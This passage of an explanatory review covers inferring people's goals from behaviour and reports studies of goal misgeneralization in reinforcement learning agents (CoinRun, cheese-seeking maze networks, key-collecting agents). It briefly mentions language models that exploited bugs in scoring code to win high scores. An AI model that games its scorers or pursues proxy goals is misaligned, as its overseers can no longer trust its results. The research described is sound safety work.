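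A wrong planning model did not always reduce accuracy. In tests on 30 journeys from each of five real people, three quarters of the way through a journey, the method ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in the block task. When simulated agents planned better than the model assumed, accuracy in the maze rose from 73 to 90 percent. But in the block task, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent when the agents had a much cruder sense of their distance from the goal.

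### Habits

Even when we model a person's planning as limited, we still assume that they are pursuing a goal. A habit is harder to interpret, because the situation triggers the action whether or not the person wants its result. Someone who has reached left for the red mug every day for a month may still reach left the morning after the mugs are swapped, and be annoyed to pick up the blue one.

An observer whose model leaves out habits will misread a habitual reach. Suppose the observer gives the goal "the red mug" a probability of 0.7 and "the mug on the left" 0.3, and expects people to reach towards the mug they want with probability 0.88. After one reach to the left, away from the red mug, the probability of "the red mug" falls to 0.24. Now suppose the observer assumes that habit sends half of all reaches to the left, whatever the person wants. Someone who wants the red mug would then reach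 left with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56, and the same reach lowers the probability of "the red mug" only to 0.58.

The observer can't learn that proportion from ordinary mornings, when habit and preference lead to the same reach. It also can't attribute every action to habit, because that is the planner that ignores rewards, which fits any behaviour and reveals nothing about what the person wants. The moments after a mistake are more informative. If the person puts the blue mug back and takes the red one, the first reach was probably a habit or a slip.

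Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that people often don't look for goals in routine behaviour. They can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing from a familiar script, such as waiting for the green light and then walking, without wondering where the pedestrian is going. The paper therefore models people as running short programs. Such a program can be enough to predict what someone will do, but a helper also needs to know whether that person would still want the result.

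### Learning a person's errors from data

A learner could try to estimate people's errors instead of assuming what they are. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, they found it difficult without prior knowledge of the errors. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

Knowing the type of error makes the problem much easier. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that a learner that knows a person's bias can sometimes infer their reward better from their actions than it could from a perfect expert's. Mistakes can show how strong a preference is, as in the earlier record of 88 red mornings and 12 blue ones.

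Work from 2025 and 2026 therefore mostly assumes a particular kind of error and estimates its details. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) focuses on biases in what people attend to. Someone who carries coffee over a laptop may care about the laptop but not have noticed it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets the person's foresight vary with the situation. Zandonati and colleagues allow for imperfect planning both in the choice of steps and in the path of each movement.

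*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the idea to people's judgments of AI systems' answers, which developers use to train those systems. Earlier methods set β for a whole scenario, so if a scenario tends to mislead people, they discount even the good judgments made in it. The paper instead adjusts β for individual responses.

These methods can still go wrong if the person changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on estimating people's errors assumes a fixed policy, and instead treats the person as still learning. A newcomer to the kitchen may take the blue mug for a week before discovering the red one, and a system that averages over the whole month would underestimate how much they now prefer the red mug.

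A learner can also allow for several possible accounts of the person's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds on what an agent might do in a new situation, given its past behaviour, when the observer is uncertain how the agent thinks the world works. If the observer doesn't know whether the person who walked to the closed café read the sign, the range of possible actions would include going back tomorrow.

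## Trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

A learner that infers a goal from someone's behaviour can infer the wrong one if its model of that person is wrong. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the learner a reward directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. But even when the designers choose the right reward, the agent may learn to pursue something else that coincided with it in training.

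### Telling this failure from others

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the intended objective, the reward function the agent trains on, from the behavioural objective, the reward function it appears to optimise in a new environment. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills but earns little of the intended reward, because its behavioural objective is a *proxy goal*, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

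Two other failures can look similar. Suppose a robot trains in a kitchen where the red mug is always on the left, and then someone swaps the mugs.

| Reward in training | What the robot does after the swap | Score on the training reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| For bringing the red mug | Fumbles and drops a mug | Low | Lost competence |
| For bringing the red mug | Smoothly brings the blue mug | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
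| For bringing the mug on the left | Smoothly brings the blue mug | High | Badly specified reward |

In the last row, the robot does what it is rewarded for, but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. The language models that METR caught exploiting bugs in scoring code also belong in that row, since they got high scores for work nobody wanted.

A low score on the true goal does not distinguish the first two rows, so researchers also have to check whether the agent has kept its skills. One way is to score it on the suspected proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this and found that agents with poor scores on the true goal could still earn the proxy reward, even though training had never used that reward.

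Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. Neither condition is unusual. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal, or that provide feedback more often.

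*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that ambiguous training can never rule out an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose two goals make the same behaviour optimal in every training situation, but in some new situation everything that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. An agent that pursues the second goal optimally everywhere also performs perfectly on the first goal in training, so a training method that may produce any capable agent with a perfect record may produce this one. The proof does not establish how likely this is, because the likelihood depends on which goals training tends to favour.

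### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles.

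This failure is harder to measure than it seems, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training and reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels. A baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 percent. The baseline has no skill at avoiding obstacles, so even this small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding them and not to any pursuit of the coin.

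Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Their trained agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat. Agents also missed the coin much less often when as few as 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place.

The agents in these experiments have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. Langosco and colleagues tested what each part had learned.

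The researchers tested the critic by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They tested the actor by making the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor kept moving right through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it.

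The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Because the two can learn different things, a correct critic would not guarantee a correct actor.

### How the coin test compares with the toy swap

Moving the coin is a position-swap test, like Woodward's experiment with infants. The permeable wall is a further test, like sliding both mugs along the shelf, because two rules that still predict the same behavior after the coin moves predict different behavior when the wall is permeable.

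| Rule | Training levels | Coin moved | Coin moved, end wall permeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Gets the coin | Runs to the end | Goes through the wall |
| Go to the end wall | Gets the coin | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Get the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |

The designs differ slightly. Woodward put another toy in the old place, but CoinRun has only one coin, so moving it leaves only the wall there.

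A more important difference is that an infant watches another person act, while the CoinRun agent learns from rewards for its own actions. The agent therefore has information that an observer lacks, because it received a reward whenever it touched the coin. But it also received the reward whenever it reached the end of the level, so its evidence fitted more than one goal, as it did for the observer at the mug shelf. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning that remains until the observer sees new environments.

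The infant also only forms an expectation about someone else, while the agent acts on what it has learned. The coin test therefore shows what the agent pursues. An agent that runs past the coin may still have registered the coin's location, as π0.5 did with the moved wine bottle.

### Other proxies

In a second task, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

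In a third task, the agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so it couldn't learn to head for a fixed place. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In the 102 trials where the agent didn't have to pass through the red line first, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The agent generalized correctly if the designers wanted it to seek yellow things and incorrectly if they wanted it to seek lines, but nothing in its training indicated which they wanted.

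In the fourth task, the proxy was a means to the intended goal. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays to show what the player is carrying.

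*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah and colleagues, describes a similar case. An agent in a grid gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 when a monster catches it without a shield. A shield destroys the monster and is then used up. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were usually still around at the end, so shields stayed useful. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting many extra shields after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes switched almost entirely to apples. The researchers chose videos that illustrate the effect, but they also published randomly selected ones.

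In another of their experiments, an agent learned to copy its partner. The task was to visit several coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the partner always visited them in the right order but could drop out partway through. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent still followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe its rewards, so in principle it had the information to notice the mistake.

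This agent was trained to pursue a goal, but it learned to imitate its partner. As long as the partner was an expert, following it earned as much reward as knowing the right order. Training on rewards therefore does not guarantee that a learner will avoid the weaknesses of copying.

Competence and goals are harder to separate in language models. In a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post about this work, one of the researchers recalls testing a model that summarised news articles. They suspected it might have learned that stating facts is important, and so would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. It sometimes invented them, but overall the model seemed to be behaving oddly rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal, so they left the case out of the paper.

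Showing that a language model acts efficiently also does not establish which goal it is pursuing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves through grid mazes with the shortest route to a known goal. This measures competence well but does not test one candidate goal against another.

### Which proxy will an agent learn?

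*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, another forum post, suggests that training tends to produce the simplest goal that works. "Go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", and should need fewer of the network's parameters, so more possible networks would implement it. The post proposes experiments to test this but does not report any. A reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more.

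Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested both goal features and training order on a much larger scale. Their agents moved through random mazes of 8 by 8 cells to reach an object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it earned a reward of −0.1. Goal objects had one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), for 12 combinations.

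The researchers first trained 12 agents, one for each object. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red and black objects, which gave 96 more. Another 190 agents had other training histories, many of which included a distractor, an object that earned no reward, bringing the total to 298.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. A new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced every pair 100 times, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two objects when neither was its goal.

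#### Consistent preferences

The agents could have behaved erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88 percent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

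The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, even for objects they had never seen in training.

#### What shaped the preferences

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red things. But this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red diamond, for example, strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

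Langosco and colleagues' agent also followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line, so a rule such as "agents generalize by shape" is too simple. Brown and Young attribute the general tendency towards shape to the type of network they used, which earlier research found to favour shape.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end, as well as crosses. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It could already reach the new goal by heading for red, so it had less need to learn about the shape.

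#### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the model, an object's value is roughly the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Each training stage raises the goal object's value until it reaches a fixed target.

A simplified version reproduces the main results. Suppose the target is 1, all values start at 0, and colour and shape are equally easy to learn. Each stage of training then splits the remaining gap to the target equally between the two. Training from scratch on a red cross gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. If the agent has already learned the red diamond, a red cross starts with a value of 0.5 because it is red. The remaining gap is only 0.5, so red and cross gain 0.25 each.

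| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The order of training matters in the second and third rows, where the goals share a colour, but reversing the order in the fourth row would change nothing. Brown and Young found the same pattern in their agents. Psychologists have long used the similar Rescorla–Wagner model to explain why animals learn little about a new signal when an old one already predicts food.

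The full model also estimates how easily agents learn each feature and how learning about one affects the others. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents, each a network with 4.8 million parameters. Once fitted, and with all values starting at 0, the model predicts that training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.90 and a red ring 0.35, so the agent should favour the shape. After training on a red diamond, it predicts 0.60 for a blue diamond and 0.68 for a red ring, so the agent should slightly favour the colour.

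The researchers compared the model with simpler versions. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. For the last column, they fitted each version to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

| Version | Fitted to all agents | One-stage agents to two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
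| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions based only on an agent's last goal were clearly worse, so its earlier training matters. Ignoring the order of the goals made little difference on the full data, which suggests that order effects are real but account for only a small part of the preferences. Fitting separate scores to each agent's observed choices gives a divergence of 0.092, which is the best any such scores could do. The full model closes nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and that limit.

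The experiment used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one simple type of maze, and trained each agent only once. The model also assumes that colour and shape contribute separately to an object's value, which suits these objects but may not suit a goal such as "the red mug, unless a guest is using it".

### Goals or habits?

We can describe the CoinRun agent without mentioning goals, as one that moves right and jumps when something is in the way. Its behavior at the permeable wall fits this description well, because an agent trying to reach a particular place would have stopped there. If this description is right, "goal misgeneralization" may be a misleading name for a habit that continues in a new setting.

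Langosco and colleagues' formal definition addresses this objection. It requires that the agent's path be more probable if the agent is pursuing some goal than if it is following a fixed rule:

P(path | some goal) > P(path | some fixed rule)

Each side is an average over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. They tested the definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

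| Path | Pursuing a goal | Following a fixed rule | Probability that a goal explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place; path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; wanders until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separates the wrong goal in the second row from the lost competence in the third. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the second kind is goal-directed by construction, since it takes the shortest route to a fixed cell from any starting point. The fixed rules were also very simple: each move depended on the type of cell straight ahead. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the result does not show that the CoinRun agent has a goal.

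Brown and Young's agents provide better evidence. The agent and both objects started in random places, so consistent preferences between objects must have come from how the objects looked rather than from a habit of moving in one direction. The agents may still have been doing something simpler than pursuing a goal, such as moving towards whatever looks most like a cross. If each colour and shape attracts an agent by a fixed amount, its choices will be consistent whether or not it represents an outcome or plans a route. The mazes also required little planning, because only about a fifth of the cells were blocked.

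Examining a network's internals can test more than observing its choices can. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During this network's training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5 by 5 cells in the top right corner.

Mini and colleagues first looked at 5,239 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to where the routes split. Using three measures of distance, they predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network has at least two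 goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

They then found 11 groups of internal values, out of 128 at one layer, that track the position of the cheese. To check that the network uses them, they replaced these values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

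The researchers could also redirect the network by changing a single value out of 32,768, at the position corresponding to a chosen part of the maze. The network then often found its way there, past the real cheese. A habit of moving up and right does not easily explain this, because the route depends on the walls and the researchers changed only the marked location.

The control was incomplete. The network sometimes ignored the edited location, especially when it was far from the usual path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than changing all 11 groups, so other parts of the network must also track its location. Subtracting the internal effect of the cheese made the network less likely to go to it, but adding more of that effect did nothing.

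The evidence for a goal of reaching the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues found an internal change that made the network more likely to go there, but the opposite change did not make it less likely to. The network may therefore have something like a goal of reaching the cheese, along with something closer to a habit of heading for the top right.

Other agents show that reward training can also produce planning. The network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Showing it the opening position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7 percent, and extra computing time should not help an agent that only has habits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a similar agent's internal plans contained far fewer mistakes about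 where the boxes would go than about its own movements, which suggests it mainly plans routes from boxes to targets and then works out how to push them. Both agents were solving the puzzle they had trained on, so these results do not show what they would do if training had favoured a proxy for the intended goal.

The CoinRun actor could still have either a habit of moving right or a goal of getting as far right as possible. Either way, it fails to get the coin. The difference would matter if the agent had to move left for a while to get around an obstacle. An agent with the goal might take the detour, while one with only the habit would get stuck.

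## Direct tests of goal inference against imitation

A fair comparison of goal inference and imitation would give both learners the same demonstrations, the same description of the world and the same new situation. Few experiments come close to this. In most experiments, the learner that infers goals also receives extra help, such as a list of the objects in the scene, which may explain its success.

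### Infants and networks on the same videos

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) introduces a set of silent animations that researchers can show to both infants and computers. The viewer looks down on a grid where one simple shape, the agent, moves around obstacles towards other shapes. The agent behaves consistently for eight trials. The test then shows either an outcome that fits what the agent was doing or one that looks more like the earlier trials but makes less sense.

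In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In their main experiment, 58 infants took part in 288 sessions, with 47 to 49 sessions for each of six tasks. As in Woodward's toy swap, the researchers treated longer looking as a sign of surprise.

| Task | What the agent did first | Unexpected event, compared with expected event | Infants looked longer at the unexpected event? |
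|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Went to the same object in about the same place | After a swap, goes to the other object rather than the familiar one | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| Multi-agent | Went to the same object in varying places | The same agent, rather than a new one, goes to the other object | No (p = 0.071, in the opposite direction) |
| Inaccessible goal | Went to the same object in varying places | Goes to the other object when the usual one is within reach rather than walled off | No (p = 0.891) |
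| Efficient agent | Took short routes around obstacles | With the obstacles changed, takes the old route rather than a short one | Yes (p = 0.008) |
| Inefficient agent | Took the same routes with no obstacles in the way | Takes a roundabout route rather than a short one | Not reliably (p = 0.119) |
| Instrumental action | Used a key to remove a barrier, then went to the object | Fetches the key when it no longer needs it, rather than going straight to the object | No (p = 0.853) |

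The result for the goal-directed task only just reached significance, and it was one of six tests. But a smaller first experiment with 26 infants had found the same two effects, which makes a chance result less likely. The task also has the same limitation as Woodward's, because the other object always stands in the old place.

The four tasks without a reliable effect don't show that infants lack these expectations. In several, the obstacles changed between the first trials and the test, so infants may have thought they were looking at a different place. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected event and may have drawn the infants' attention. The infants had also never handled anything like the key. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency even from an agent that has wasted effort before, but the evidence for this is thin. Infants' responses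 to the inefficient and efficient agents didn't differ reliably, but their response to the inefficient agent was not reliable in itself.

The researchers then tested three neural networks. Two were behaviour-cloning networks, which predicted the agent's next move. One averaged what it had seen over each trial, ignoring order, and the other read each trial in sequence. The third network predicted the next frame of the video. All three had first been trained on simpler episodes. In about 10,000 of these, two objects stood close to the agent in varying places and the agent always chose the same one. In another 10,000, the agent travelled around obstacles to a single object. To pass the goal-directed test, a network had to combine what it had learned from both kinds of episode.

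None of the three networks predicted that the agent would pursue the same object as before. The averaging network predicted a return to the old place, and the other two networks' predictions showed no clear preference for either the old object or the old place. Gandhi and colleagues found that those two predicted a move to the closer object in about 70 percent of trials.

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise across the six tasks was from the infants'. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical viewer with no expectations would have been closer, at 0.143, but the comparison favors such a viewer because the infants themselves had no reliable expectation in four of the tasks.

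The eight trials before the goal-directed test resemble the month of identical mornings at the mug shelf, because they hardly separate the object from the place. The earlier training did separate them. Suppose a learner starts with no idea what share of agents follow objects rather than places, and treats every share as equally likely. The networks trained on about 8,000 of the episodes with two objects, and if the agent in every one follows an object, the learner should expect the next agent to do so with probability

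(8,000 + 1) ÷ (8,000 + 2) ≈ 0.9999

So the networks had enough evidence to learn the right prior. But to use that evidence, a learner has to treat "that object" and "that place" as competing explanations, and to treat a step towards a nearby object and a long trip around a wall as the same kind of act.

### A Bayesian model on the same tasks

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse planning to the benchmark. Its model gives each agent two lasting traits, a preference among the objects and a level of efficiency (the β in the usual planning formula). The model starts with a probability distribution over both traits and updates it after each trial.

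The model starts by treating every strength of preference as equally likely. After an agent chooses the same one of two objects eight times, the model assigns a probability of (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 0.9, to the agent choosing it again. When a wall cuts off the preferred object, the model excludes it and rescales the probabilities, so the other object's probability rises from 0.1 to 1. When a new agent appears, the model again treats every strength of preference as equally likely.

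The model measures how much a test video changes the inferred goal, how much it changes the estimate of efficiency, and how improbable the movements are. The researchers tuned a small classifier on artificial examples to turn each measure into a plausibility score, then multiplied the three scores.

The table shows how often each method rated the implausible video in a pair as less plausible than the other. Guessing would score 50 percent.

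| Task | Cloning, averaging network | Cloning, sequential network | Video prediction | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same object after a swap | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Blocked object | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Old route is now inefficient | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Inefficiency is odder from an efficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
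| Key only when needed | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |

The score of 26.3 means that the averaging network's predictions favored the old place in almost three quarters of the pairs. The networks did well where their training had directly covered the skill. On efficient routes, the video network outperformed the Bayesian model, although it had no built-in planner.

The researchers gave the Bayesian model a lot of help. It received the exact position and identity of everything in the grid, while the networks worked from images. A variant that extracted this information from 3D scenes performed similarly. The researchers also wrote the grid's rules by hand, including the penalty for each move and how keys work, supplied the planner, and specified that an agent's goal is always an object.

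That last decision could account for the whole result in the first row. Suppose the model also considered the goal "that place", gave it the same prior probability as "that object", and saw eight trials in which the object never moved. It would then expect the agent to follow the object after the swap with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is no better than guessing. Small variations in position during the eight trials might help a little. The score of 99.7 therefore shows that inverse planning gives the right answer once somebody has told it that agents want objects. MacGlashan and Littman's grid learner had similar help.

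Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the model's prior knowledge for its success. They propose switching off each measure of surprise in turn, but this would not show how much that knowledge contributed. The model also scores over 96 percent on tasks where 11-month-olds had no reliable expectation, so it is not a description of infants that age.

### Later networks on the benchmark

The networks in the table date from 2021, and newer ones have done better without inverse planning. *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* (Hein and Diepold, 2022) tested a video transformer, a network that uses attention to relate different parts of a video. The transformer matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, but an analysis of its errors showed that it tended to exploit peculiarities of the training data.

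*Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced IRENE, a network that outperformed earlier methods on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks, by up to 48.9 percent. Unlike those methods, it could attach a preference to a particular agent, and it was better at telling efficient agents from inefficient ones. Networks can therefore learn more from these episodes than the ones tested in 2021 did.

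IRENE's design suggests that earlier networks lacked a way to represent separate items and the relations between them. It represents agents and the state of the world with a graph neural network, which can do this instead of treating a scene as one undivided image. According to *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), infants acquire a few core concepts early and build on them, whereas most AI models learn everything at once. A network that learned about objects first and agents afterwards would need less help from its designers than the Bayesian model, and might still treat objects as candidate goals.

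### Inferring a task from one to three demonstrations

The robot system of Zandonati and colleagues, called Rational Inverse Reasoning, allows a cleaner comparison, because the researchers removed the inference and left most of the rest in place. The full system works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, looks at one to three demonstrations and writes several candidate programs. Each program takes a scene and returns a set of goals, with any required order and constraints.
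2. A planner works out other ways in which the person could have met each program's requirements.
3. The system scores each program by how sensible the person's actions would have been if that program described their intent.
4. The vision-language model sees the scores and writes improved programs.
5. In a new scene, the best program sets the goals and the planner finds the movements.

The score is higher for programs that account for details. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright, and that only 1 in 50 of the easy ways to get it there would keep it upright by chance. The demonstration is then about 50 times more probable under "put it on the coaster and keep it upright" than under "put it on the coaster". Three such demonstrations multiply the odds by 50³, or 125,000. But a habit can look like a requirement. If the person always carries mugs past the window out of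 habit, the same calculation may give a higher score to a goal that includes passing the window.

People demonstrated 35 tasks, such as "put every box on the left", by moving coloured shapes around a simulated table. The researchers compared the full system with a version in which the vision-language model checked its own programs but got no feedback from the planner. Both versions received scene descriptions and used the planner to act. The table shows how often each version completed the task in a new scene.

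| Simulated tasks | With the planner's scores | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one demonstration | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial, three demonstrations | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| With conditions, sequences or counting, three demonstrations | 24.0% | 14.5% |

Extra demonstrations helped the full system far more than the other version, as one would expect if the scores let the full system rule out programs that fit the first demonstration by accident.

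On a real robot arm, with four long sorting and tidying tasks, the full system outperformed a vision-language model used as a planner by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three. It identified the intended task in three of the four cases. The reduced versions never did, and the few scenes they got right were coincidences. Removing the rationality scores cut success after three demonstrations from 57 to 10 percent. This 47-point drop is larger than the 28-point lead, probably because another reduced version, which also lacked the scene descriptions, did better. Zandonati and colleagues suspect that without the scores, the vision-language model overfitted its programs to the descriptions.

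These results are good evidence that scoring programs against demonstrations helps a system that already has objects, a planner and a stock of plausible tasks. They don't show that it beats imitation, because none of the methods compared was a cloned policy. The scores are used both to reject programs that the demonstration doesn't satisfy and to rank the rest by how sensible they make the person's actions look. The reduced version lost both functions, so the ranking may account for only part of the benefit. Testing a version that still rejects programs but doesn't rank them would show how much.

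The check also gives a probability of zero to any goal that the person never achieves. If someone holds the mug over the coaster and then puts it elsewhere, the system can't infer that they wanted it on the coaster. In this respect the system does worse than the 18-month-olds in Meltzoff's study, who completed acts they had only seen an adult fail at. The system can still infer the goal if the person first drops the mug in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake.

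### Scripts instead of goals

Jha and colleagues report an apparent counterexample, a method that predicts people well in new places without inferring their goals. The method, ROTE, prompts a language model to write 30 short programs that might produce the observed behaviour, such as "follow the wall clockwise". ROTE uses Bayes' rule to weight each program by how many of the agent's actions it predicts correctly and how plausible the language model rated it. It then predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the programs.

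The researchers compared ROTE with cloning, with a language model that predicts actions directly, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose goals and beliefs and then applies inverse planning. They tested all four methods on ten scripted agents that moved around a small grid of walls and coloured blocks, ten people who acted out the same scripts, and language-model agents that did chores in a simulated home.

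The table gives each method's best accuracy with any of three language models at predicting the next ten actions in the grid and the next tool used in the home. The bottom row gives the expected accuracy of guessing uniformly among 6 actions in the grid and 19 tools in the home.

| Method | Scripted agents | People | Simulated home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Language model alone | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
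| AutoToM | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Guessing | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

ROTE was also reliably better than cloning in all three settings. In the grid, it did about as well as 25 people who tried to predict the same behaviour.

The comparison with goal inference is much less informative than it looks. AutoToM scored no better than guessing in two of the three settings, and with two of the three language models it scored zero in all three. Even a method that always inferred the wrong goal should sometimes predict the right step, so the zeros suggest the software failed to produce usable answers. A working inverse planner might have done much better.

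The choice of behaviour also favoured scripts. People were instructed to act out ten scripts, seven of which were patrols of some kind, and an observer can predict the next step of a patrol without knowing its purpose. ROTE did better than human predictors on some repetitive patterns, such as moving up until blocked and then down, but they were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

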